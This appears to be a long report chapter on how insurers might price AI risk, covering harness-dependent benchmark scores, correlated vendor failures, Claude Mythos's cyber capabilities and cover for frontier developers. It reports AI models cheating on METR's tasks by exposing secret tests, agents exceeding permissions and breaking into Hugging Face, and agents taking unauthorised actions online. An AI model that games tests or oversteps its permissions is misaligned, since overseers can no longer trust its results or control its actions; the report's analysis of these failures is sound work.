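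### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other.

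The setups used different harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to its task. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long sessions so that the model could reuse earlier work. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains almost none of the gap:

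| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Turning down the reasoning effort would make a client's agent much weaker with the Standard harness but would hardly affect it with the Provider Adapter. An underwriter can't learn the harness, the effort setting or their effect from the vendor's name on an application form.

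TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, also compared scores from different harnesses. It set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested on the Standard harness. Those figures make Astra's score about 13 times as high as Sol's, but on the same harness it was eight times as high. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar harness effect, in which Sol's score improved when its reasoning was preserved and its sessions were condensed.

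ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare vendors, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its own vendor's features. An underwriter ranking vendors would need the Standard scores, but a client's agent may use the vendor's features or the client's own harness, which nobody has scored. The test measures how well a model learns puzzle games, and a model that does well on it could still misquote a bank's fees.

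### How to score a cheat

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

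In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. For example, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that exposed a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
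|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The choice of scoring rule also changes the ranking of vendors. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the restricted Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be a huge jump. Agreeing on a scoring rule wouldn't fully solve this, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

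The cheating rate is probably more informative to an insurer than the time horizon. Suppose two coding agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks honestly. The first admits that it failed the remaining 20, while the second admits to ten failures and fakes success on ten. Both score 80 if cheating counts as failure, but the second scores 90 if cheating counts as success. An insurer should prefer the first agent, because its owner knows which tasks to redo, while the second agent's ten faked results may go straight to customers. Underwriters should ask for the cheating rate as a separate figure.

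Safeguards can distort a comparison too. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that Astra never did. The comparison mentions safeguards only for Sol. If Astra's were switched on, some of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the model. OpenAI also designed the test, so an insurer has reason to want another organisation to repeat it.

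An outside evaluator isn't always fully independent, though. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on private information. If vendors can withhold bad results, the published scores will make the vendors that do so most often look better than they are.

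### Giving every vendor the same test

Scores can rank vendors only if every model has the same setup, safeguards and scoring rules. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tries to make safety tests comparable in this way. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, gives each system about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, including defamation, privacy, self-harm and specialised advice. Software judges whether the answers are acceptable, and MLCommons grades the system from "Poor" to "Excellent".

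AILuminate's grades are too coarse for pricing. A "Good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, so one "Good" system could give three times as many as another. Some of the categories, such as defamation, resemble claims a business might face, but others concern crimes and weapons and have little to do with a shop's chatbot. The original tests also consist of one prompt and one answer, while Trout and colleagues warn that a model that refuses a harmful request at first has often become more compliant by the tenth message.

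Outsiders can't check whether such grades predict insurance losses, because they would need claims data. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI insurance products they studied had a published record of how its claims developed over time. An insurer could compare grades with losses privately if it recorded which model was involved in each claim.

A more direct way to compare vendors is to take one client's agent, keep its instructions, tools and filters, and swap in each vendor's model. Suppose the agent fails 10 of 5,000 test conversations with one model and 15 of 5,000 with another. The second failure rate is 50% higher, but if the models were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. With the same failure rates over 50,000 conversations per model, or 100 failures against 150, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

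Even a clear result might apply only to that agent. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can have "radically different failure profiles" because their guardrails, instructions and data differ. An insurer that has tested the client's own agent doesn't need a vendor discount, since the agent's failure rate already reflects the model. Vendor ratings would be most useful for small policies, where testing each agent costs too much.

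The insurer would have to rate each version of a model, not the vendor as a whole. A vendor may sell a fast, cheap model alongside a slower one that reasons more, and the two fail in different ways. According to Trout and colleagues, most developers keep a backup model from another vendor ready. A client that got a discount for using one vendor's model could be using a competitor's during an outage.

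### Three vendors and a thousand claims

The vendor's name is more useful for working out how many of an insurer's clients could fail together. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI account for over 80% of the market, but describe this figure in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the enterprise market for access to models. The two shares can differ, because one large company may spend as much as a thousand small ones.

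The combined share also overstates the effect of one failure. If each of the three vendors had 27% of the market, a fault at one would reach 27% of users, not 81%. An insurer needs to know how its own clients are divided among the vendors, which it can learn by asking the clients.

Kalinich (2025), who works for the insurance broker Aon, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* that traditional insurance depends on uncorrelated risks. Tom's Hardware reports that he later told the Financial Times insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. The Decoder gives the number of losses as 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

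A thousand losses of $400,000 add up to as much as one loss of $400 million, but an insurer can cap what it pays for one company's loss with a policy limit. If it sells 1,000 policies with limits of $10 million each, every limit may look prudent, but one faulty model could still cost it $10 billion.

Leung and colleagues base their analysis of vendor concentration on Kalinich's remarks, and he co-wrote the blueprint by Trout and colleagues, so these sources aren't independent of each other. But other firms share his concern. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports that the reinsurance broker considers AI failures harder to model than natural catastrophes because they can spread quickly across industries and countries. A reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, but companies in both places may use the same AI model.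 Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* describes similar concerns at another reinsurance broker.

### The cost of failing together

Take the earlier example of 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. Links between the losses don't change the expected loss, but they greatly change the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from that average:

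| How losses occur | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Loss in a 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every client's loss is independent | $10 million | $3 million | $19 million |
| Nine tenths of each client's risk is independent, and one tenth comes from a failure that hits everyone | $10 million | $32 million | $18 million |
| Three vendors have equal shares, and all of a vendor's clients fail together | $10 million | $57 million | $333 million |
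| All clients fail together | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

If all clients fail together, insuring more of them doesn't make the insurer's losses more predictable. With 10,000 clients instead of 1,000, the standard deviation would still be about ten times the expected loss.

The row with one tenth of the risk shared is the most worrying, because the insurer could easily miss the danger. Each client has a 0.1% chance per year of a loss from the shared failure, so the failure happens once in 1,000 years on average. Losses in a 1-in-200 year are therefore slightly lower than if all losses were independent, and an insurer that held just enough capital for such a year would have almost nothing set aside for a $1 billion loss. Nobody knows whether a ruinous failure at a model vendor happens once in 1,000 years or once in 50, because the vendors haven't been in business long enough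 for anyone to measure how often such failures occur.

These figures give an insurer a good reason, apart from test scores, to charge by vendor. Suppose it has 800 clients with Vendor A and 200 with Vendor B, and all of a vendor's clients fail together. The worst loss it has to prepare for is $800 million, from a failure at Vendor A. Another client of Vendor A raises this by $1 million, and the extra capital costs about $99,000 a year if investors want a 10% return. Another client of Vendor B doesn't raise it at all. The insurer could therefore charge Vendor B's client much less, even if Vendor B's model were twice as likely to fail. Real clients share only part of their risk, so the right discount would be far smaller, but it could still outweigh a modest difference in test results.

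Spreading clients across vendors only partly solves the problem. Trout and colleagues list several causes that could affect all the vendors at once, such as an attack that works on every model, or a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Three cloud companies also supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. A single court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for something that previously carried no liability. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse.

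### Testing for shared faults

None of these shared weaknesses has yet caused a known catastrophe. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to make it more agreeable, then reversed the change within a week because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Trout and colleagues think the risk of linked losses is currently low or manageable, partly because vendors fix flaws quickly and developers have backup models. Backups help when a model stops working, but they are much less useful when it keeps working and gives bad advice, because nothing prompts the client to switch.

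An underwriter who tests clients one by one could find that each client's agent fails in 0.1% of conversations and still not know which row of the table applies. To find out, the insurer has to give different clients' agents the same test cases and check whether they fail the same ones. Suppose two agents each fail 20 of the same 1,000 cases. If their failures were unrelated, they would usually share none, or perhaps one. If they share 15, the agents almost certainly have a common fault, and the vendor's model is the first place to look.

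This method finds only faults that already exist, so tests run a month before the GPT-4o update would have missed its faults. The insurer could keep a standard set of cases and run it whenever a vendor releases a new version. This would be cheap because the clients share the model. For example, a $50,000 run spread over 1,000 clients would cost $50 per client. The insurer could then warn all of them about a bad update before the claims arrived.

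Insurers can also get a warning from claims and performance reports. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re's clients report their models' performance regularly, so the company can spot several models getting worse at the same time. Munich Re also caps its payout under each guarantee. These measures could reduce the cost of a vendor's failure, though they don't prevent it.

Some failures occur only when agents interact. For example, a company's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent might each pass every test alone, then keep reacting to each other's mistakes until the purchasing agent has ordered far too much stock. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time. They want insurers to test groups of agents and to map which models, cloud companies, tools and data sources their clients share. They believe nobody tracks these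 shared dependencies systematically yet. Insurers could start by adding a few questions to their application forms.

### Excluding a vendor's failures

Insurers can also refuse to cover losses that originate with the vendor. Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for now, and it would leave clients with more cover than a general AI exclusion. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to adopt such exclusions, or special limits for linked losses, before developing more elaborate solutions. They found no product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders.

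How insurers word the exclusion matters a great deal. Trout and colleagues would exclude outages, defects and hallucinations in the underlying model. But protection against hallucinations is one of the main reasons to buy AI insurance, and excluding them all would leave many clients with little worth paying for.

The claims adjuster, who decides whether the policy covers a loss, would also have to work out what caused the mistake. Suppose a mortgage lender's AI agent promises a customer an interest rate the lender doesn't offer. The vendor's model may have invented the rate, or the lender may have given the agent last year's rates or told it never to say that it doesn't know. Only the first case should fall under the exclusion, but the customer sees the same wrong rate in all three.

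Trout and colleagues suggest that the adjuster rerun the conversation on the vendor's model without the lender's additions. If the bare model invents a rate in 2 of 100 attempts and the lender's full agent does so in 60, the lender's setup is mostly responsible. If both invent a rate in 60 attempts, the model is mostly responsible. To run this test, the adjuster needs logs of the conversation, the model version, the lender's instructions and every document the agent retrieved. Even good logs may not be enough if the vendor has withdrawn that version, or if the agent read a web page that has since changed.

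American courts usually require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs would tend to help the client. An insurer that wants to rely on this exclusion should therefore make logging a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. Paying a $20,000 claim would probably cost less than investigating it.

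An insurer could avoid much of this work by limiting the exclusion to failures that affect many clients. For example, it could set aside $50 million for any one vendor failure and divide the money among the clients affected. If their claims came to $200 million, each would receive a quarter of its loss. A lender whose model hallucinated in an isolated case would still have full cover. But clients couldn't know in advance how much protection they had, because it would depend on how many others claimed for the same failure.

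Insurers also have to define what counts as one event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. With AI, the question could arise within a single policy. Suppose an agent gives 50 customers the same wrong answer, each loses $40,000, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible per event. If these count as 50 events, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one, the insurer pays $1.95 million of the $2 million total. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify in advance whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

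If the insurer excludes a vendor's failure, the client will usually bear the cost, because vendors limit their liability by contract. Copyright is a partial exception. Leung and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promise to cover some intellectual property claims against customers who follow the vendor's terms. None of the three accepts open-ended liability for what its customers' agents do.

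## Claude Mythos Preview: whether a dangerous capability finding can be priced

An AI model can raise an insurer's losses even if none of the insurer's clients use it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Anthropic gave selected technology and security companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix the flaws before criminals found them. Cyber insurers then had to decide how to respond to a tool that most attackers couldn't yet use.

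### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to carry it out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

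Ten attempts per checkpoint give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. If the two were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in three. The newer checkpoint is probably better, because it also completed the institute's other simulated network, which no model had done before. But 20 attempts are too few to justify an insurer doubling its loss estimate because the score doubled.

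The test was also easier than a real attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked the security software that many companies have, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access, but doesn't know whether it could attack well-defended ones. But the test may also understate the danger, because the model's results were still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit.

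An underwriter also needs to know which version the testers used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some early comparisons found Mythos and GPT-5.5 about equal because they used an older version of Mythos, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks showed that the April version was much better at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

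### From a success rate to an annual loss

To estimate what such a model could cost in a year, an insurer has to multiply four numbers:

expected annual loss = attempts × share of targets that are unprotected × success rate against unprotected targets × average cost of a success

Insurers know most about the cost. Pain and Romanosky, writing for the Geneva Association, put the median loss from a breach at nearly $3 million and the average for the worst tenth of events in 2024 at more than $28 million. If both figures describe the same incidents, the overall average is at least about $4 million, because the worst tenth contribute at least $2.8 million to it and the 40% between them and the median contribute at least another $1.2 million or so.

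Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and attackers with a model like Mythos make 1,000 attempts on them a year. One target in five is unprotected, and the model succeeds against 30% of those, as in the April test. That makes 60 successful attacks, which cost $240 million at $4 million each. The number of attempts and the share of unprotected targets are invented, and an insurer would have little idea of the first:

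| Attempts per year | Loss at a 7% success rate | Loss at 30% | Loss at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $5.2 million |
| 100 | $5.6 million | $24 million | $52 million |
| 1,000 | $56 million | $240 million | $520 million |
| 10,000 | $560 million | $2.4 billion | $5.2 billion |

Uncertainty about the test result changes the expected loss by a factor of about nine, while uncertainty about the number of attempts changes it by a factor of 1,000. If the institute ran its test 1,000 times and saw 300 successes, it could narrow the success rate to between 27% and 33%, but the insurer still wouldn't know whether to expect a loss of $2.4 million or $2.4 billion.

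The number of attempted attacks depends first on who can get the model. It may be close to zero while Anthropic restricts access, although Weiss's Casualty Actuarial Society article, *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?*, mentions reports of unauthorised access. BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, points out that Mythos's capabilities don't appear to be unique to it. Some attackers would also use the model for attacks they would have made anyway. The premium already allows for those attacks, so the insurer should add only the extra losses to it.

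The share of unprotected targets can rise even if no client becomes more careless. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time from when a flaw is disclosed to when it is exploited fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Installing updates once a month, which would usually have been soon enough in 2018, would now usually be too late.

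But most flaws never lead to a loss. The cyber insurer Coalition says the American cybersecurity agency lists only 732 of the flaws it counted, or 1.1%, as exploited. Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, but an insurer can't treat each one as a future claim. The exploited share could rise if AI makes exploits cheap to develop, and no test of a model in a simulated network would show by how much.

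### Deliberate attacks and shared software

Leung and colleagues set out six conditions for insurability. The one about intentional acts is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because it concerns acts by the policyholder, and a hacked company didn't intend the attack, just as a burgled shop didn't intend the burglary. Moral hazard remains, because an insured company may be slower to fix its software.

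Whether losses happen by chance is less clear. From the client's point of view they do, but attackers choose their targets and learn from one another. A successful ransomware attack can attract more criminals, whereas a fire at one factory doesn't make fires at others more profitable. Attacks can therefore increase in frequency much faster than fires.

The biggest problem is that the losses may not be independent. The losses from the 60 successful attacks in the example would be fairly independent if attackers used a different flaw for each, but they could all occur in the same weekend if attackers used one flaw in software that all the clients run. Help Net Security's *Reading between the lines of a cyber insurance policy* (2026) cites a Lloyd's scenario in which a major attack on financial payment systems costs the world economy about $3.5 trillion. That is more than 200 times the global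 cyber premiums for 2025, which National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate* puts at an estimated $15 billion.

Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks (Help Net Security). Models like Mythos could make this exclusion less useful. Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that individual hackers regularly released worms (malware that spreads by itself) from 1998 to 2005. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. If AI enabled a criminal gang to release a worm like NotPetya, the exclusion wouldn't apply, and insurers would have to pay for a kind of catastrophe they thought they had excluded.

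### Gallagher Re's argument about restricted models

Gallagher Re published a paper on Mythos in June 2026. Pocock, who wrote its summary, describes restricted distribution as a fourth category of frontier model, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. The people insurers rely on to evaluate models can't get access to Mythos. Rosanes quotes Pocock as saying that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". According to Risk & Insurance's summary of the paper, insurers without access will be left "pricing uncertainty rather than risk", which usually means higher premiums, narrower cover or both. The UK institute tested Mythos and published the results, but Gallagher Re thinks insurers need wider access than that, according to Reinsurance News.

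The paper also explains why Gallagher Re considers current evaluations unfit for underwriting. A model with a high score can still make inconsistent decisions, and developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. The best models score 95% or more on some widely used tests, so an underwriter can't use those tests to tell a good risk from a bad one.

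These are good objections to pricing a retailer's chatbot from benchmark scores, but a retailer without access to Mythos couldn't use it in a chatbot, so insurers didn't need to price that risk. Mythos mattered to insurers mainly because attackers might use it against clients with cyber insurance. Wider access would help insurers estimate how often such attacks would succeed, but they would still have to guess how many would be attempted. Pocock's statement is therefore too optimistic, because insurers may be unable to price a model's misuse even after a thorough independent evaluation.

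Gallagher Re is more convincing on how long the restriction will help. It compares Mythos with the hacking tools that leaked from the US National Security Agency in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti report that attackers used those tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms within two months. Gallagher Re also estimates that Chinese developers are about six months behind American ones. A cyber policy typically lasts a year, so an insurer that sells one while a model is restricted should assume that attackers may have something similar before the policy ends.

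### Changing the terms instead of the price

An underwriter can act on the finding without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a policy limit of $10 million, and can pay at most $3 billion in claims. If attackers exploited a flaw in common software and 5% of the clients claimed their full limit, the insurer would owe $5 billion and fail. With a $5 million limit, it would owe $2.5 billion and survive. To justify lowering the limit, the underwriter only needs to think this scenario is plausible enough to prepare for.

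Exclusions were the first response people in the market discussed. Garlick (2026), in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*, quotes George Grimshaw of the broker Clear Group, who thought insurers might exclude AI-enabled attacks and Lloyd's might require this across its market. But Airmic, a British association of risk managers, sees no clear evidence that insurers are seeking such exclusions. Most cyber policies cover an incident whatever method the attacker used. An exclusion for AI-enabled attacks would be very hard to apply because investigators often couldn't tell whether the attacker had used AI.

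Some insurers are rewriting policies to exclude attacks or outages that affect a large part of the economy, according to TechTarget's *6 things to check in your cyber insurance policy fine print*. The client is still covered for isolated incidents, as with an exclusion limited to widespread failures of a vendor's model, and the insurer doesn't have to know how an attack worked.

Insurers can also require faster patching. Even before Mythos, *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (DiSabatino, 2025) reported that some insurers denied claims from clients that hadn't fixed a known flaw within a set period. Tiago Henriques of Coalition objects that clients must then either chase thousands of flaws that attackers will probably never use or risk having a claim denied. Mythos strengthens both arguments. Late patching is more dangerous if attackers can exploit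 a flaw within hours, but a company's staff may be unable to keep up if AI finds many more flaws.

A better approach is to tell clients which flaws to fix. National Law Review says insurers may require an applicant to fix specific weaknesses found by the insurer's scans before they issue or renew a policy. Fixes may still come too late for a flaw that attackers exploit in ten hours, so the insurer should also ask how quickly the client can detect and contain a break-in. Airmic says insurers already place more emphasis on this.

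### Catastrophe models and capital

CyberCube, a company that models cyber catastrophes for insurers, used Mythos as a reason to review its assumptions about bad years. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives the chances that an insurer's loss ratio will be well above plan:

| Rise in the loss ratio above plan | Chance | Extra claims on $200 million of premiums |
|---|---|---|
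| 10 percentage points | 25% | $20 million |
| 20 percentage points | 10% | $40 million |
| 30 percentage points | Low single digits | $60 million |

The chances come from the model's existing settings, so they don't measure the effect of Mythos. They may also be too low. American cyber insurers' loss ratios rose by 30 points on average in 2019, according to CyberCube. If the yearly chance of such a rise is 3%, it should happen about once in 33 years, but cyber insurance is less than 30 years old and has already had at least one.

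CyberCube's catastrophe model also has a "High" frequency mode, which simulates a period when attacks are easier to carry out or attackers are less cautious. CyberCube suggests that both may now be true. An insurer could run its portfolio through this mode and check whether it has enough capital to survive the simulated losses. It would have to judge whether the scenario is likely enough to justify the cost of holding that capital, but it wouldn't need an exact probability.

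For actuaries, Weiss suggests revisiting assumptions about frequency, particularly where many clients depend on one company, such as Amazon or Microsoft for cloud computing. He also thinks actuaries may need to give more weight to each client's vulnerability and resilience. That extra weight is probably the most direct way for the Mythos finding to affect a premium. Suppose a well-protected client has an expected loss of $10,000 and a badly protected one $30,000. If AI doubled successful attacks on badly protected companies only, the second client's expected loss would rise to $60,000, which would justify a much larger discount for the well-protected client. The institute's test is weak evidence for a larger discount, because it showed success against an undefended network and didn't include a defended one for comparison.

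### Why prices kept falling

Six months after the announcement, cyber insurance was still getting cheaper. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported on October 6 that repeated warnings about Mythos from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, hadn't affected prices. If claims rose tenfold, an insurer that now pays out 45 cents per dollar of premium would pay out $4.50. Insurers clearly don't expect that. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) quotes an insurer's chief executive, Jim Williamson, who thinks that defenders have the advantage and that the media exaggerates the danger.

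However, low prices are weak evidence of low risk. In July, Help Net Security reported that US rates had fallen for eleven quarters in a row because insurers had more capacity than they could sell, even as reported losses rose. An insurer that raised its prices alone would lose clients to competitors, whatever it thought of Mythos.

Waiting for claims is partly defensible because cyber insurers find out about attacks fairly quickly. At the 2.35% annual rate that Marsh McLennan found among its clients, an insurer with 10,000 clients would receive reports of about 20 attacks a month. If attacks doubled to 40 a month, the insurer would notice almost at once and could raise prices as policies came up for renewal. A 10% increase would be hard to distinguish from chance even after a year, but it would do much less damage.

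Insurers don't always react as fast as the data would allow. According to CyberCube, when ransomware claims surged, insurers collectively recognised the losses of 2019 only when they saw the annual results early in 2020. Waiting for claims data also wouldn't help against a worm that hits thousands of clients at once, because the first claims would come from the catastrophe itself.

### Models that estimate the damage

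Researchers have tried to estimate the numbers that a capability evaluation leaves out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Much of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

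To link these numbers to AI capabilities, the researchers asked experts to estimate, for example, how many attackers there would be if a model could solve a particular hacking task from a benchmark. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then estimated again after discussing the answers in a workshop. This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

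In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. This fits the table of losses above, where the insurer knows least about the number of attempts. But the researchers found that all four numbers contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total damage, so better data on attempts alone wouldn't be enough.

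The estimates also varied widely. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in damage than the language model's, sometimes more than ten times as large. The experts' estimates were so skewed that the average was higher than at least three quarters of the possible values. An insurer that based its premium on the average would therefore probably charge too much, but could also charge far too little. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out how defenders would respond and whether a developer's safeguards would work.

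A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that describing the whole model to experts and asking them directly for the expected annual damage would be more accurate. The commenter also doubts that insurers can infer much about Mythos's likely impact from its benchmark scores. Direct estimates might well be more accurate, but they wouldn't show an insurer which assumption to change when new evidence arrived.

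Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used a risk model and also asked experts and forecasters directly. They considered an AI model that would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop, within three months, the kind of exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that those worms caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, and that a worst-case version could cause around $100 billion. In their risk model, such an AI model would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The experts' and forecasters' answers implied that the risk would rise about three- to fivefold.

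These estimates come from only 17 to 21 respondents per round, and the researchers call them order-of-magnitude guides. They are also for an AI model that anyone can download and use without safeguards, unlike Mythos. The survey began in July 2025 and ended before the Mythos announcement. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

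These rough figures help show what an insurer could do with a capability finding. Suppose insurers would pay for 10% of the damage from a worm (an invented share). An extra $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year would then cost them $100 million to $1 billion, or about 0.7% to 7% of global cyber premiums. An insurer could add that to its prices without losing many clients. But the worst-case worm would cost insurers $10 billion, about two thirds of a year's premiums, in a single event. The finding would therefore affect the limits an insurer offers and the capital it holds much more than its average premium.

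### Biological weapons and loss of control

Even these rough estimates depend on a record of past cyber losses. That record is disputed, but GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 estimates of the annual damage. There is much less data on larger attacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a scenario in which a blackout affects around 100 million Americans for about a week, which would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

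Biological weapons and loss of control are even harder to price. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios are unprecedented by definition, and that weapons designed with AI would differ from past threats. It therefore predicts that early estimates will rely heavily on expert judgement, which the American nuclear regulator also uses for power plants. But nuclear experts can draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail, while experts on AI-assisted bioterrorism have almost no comparable data.

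If a developer finds that its model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, an insurer might guess that there will be between one attempt every 20 years and five a year, that between 0.1% and 10% will succeed, and that each success will cost between $10 million and $10 trillion. The highest estimate of the annual loss would be ten billion times the lowest, compared with about 9,000 times in the table of cyber losses. An insurer could not sensibly base a premium on the biological estimate, but it could still use the finding to exclude or cap such losses.

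For loss of control, the AI Security Institute has at least counted the test runs in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet (10 of 122). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions recorded. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so the count doesn't show what an uncontained one would cost. Trout and colleagues conclude that ordinary insurance can't cover the most extreme biological and loss-of-control losses, and that these losses need purpose-built arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers.

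## Insuring the frontier developers, and the nuclear precedent

In October 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public, The Wall Street Journal asked insurers and brokers how much cover the biggest AI developers can buy. According to its report, which Hindustan Times republished, the developers have ordinary corporate policies such as general liability and cyber insurance, but claims could exceed their limits. Insurers that specialise in AI put the developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit from high estimates, but nobody in the report claims that enough cover exists. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

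### How much cover developers have

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and OpenAI may have bought more since. That amount is a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS says the settlement came from Anthropic's balance sheet, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance didn't pay all of it.

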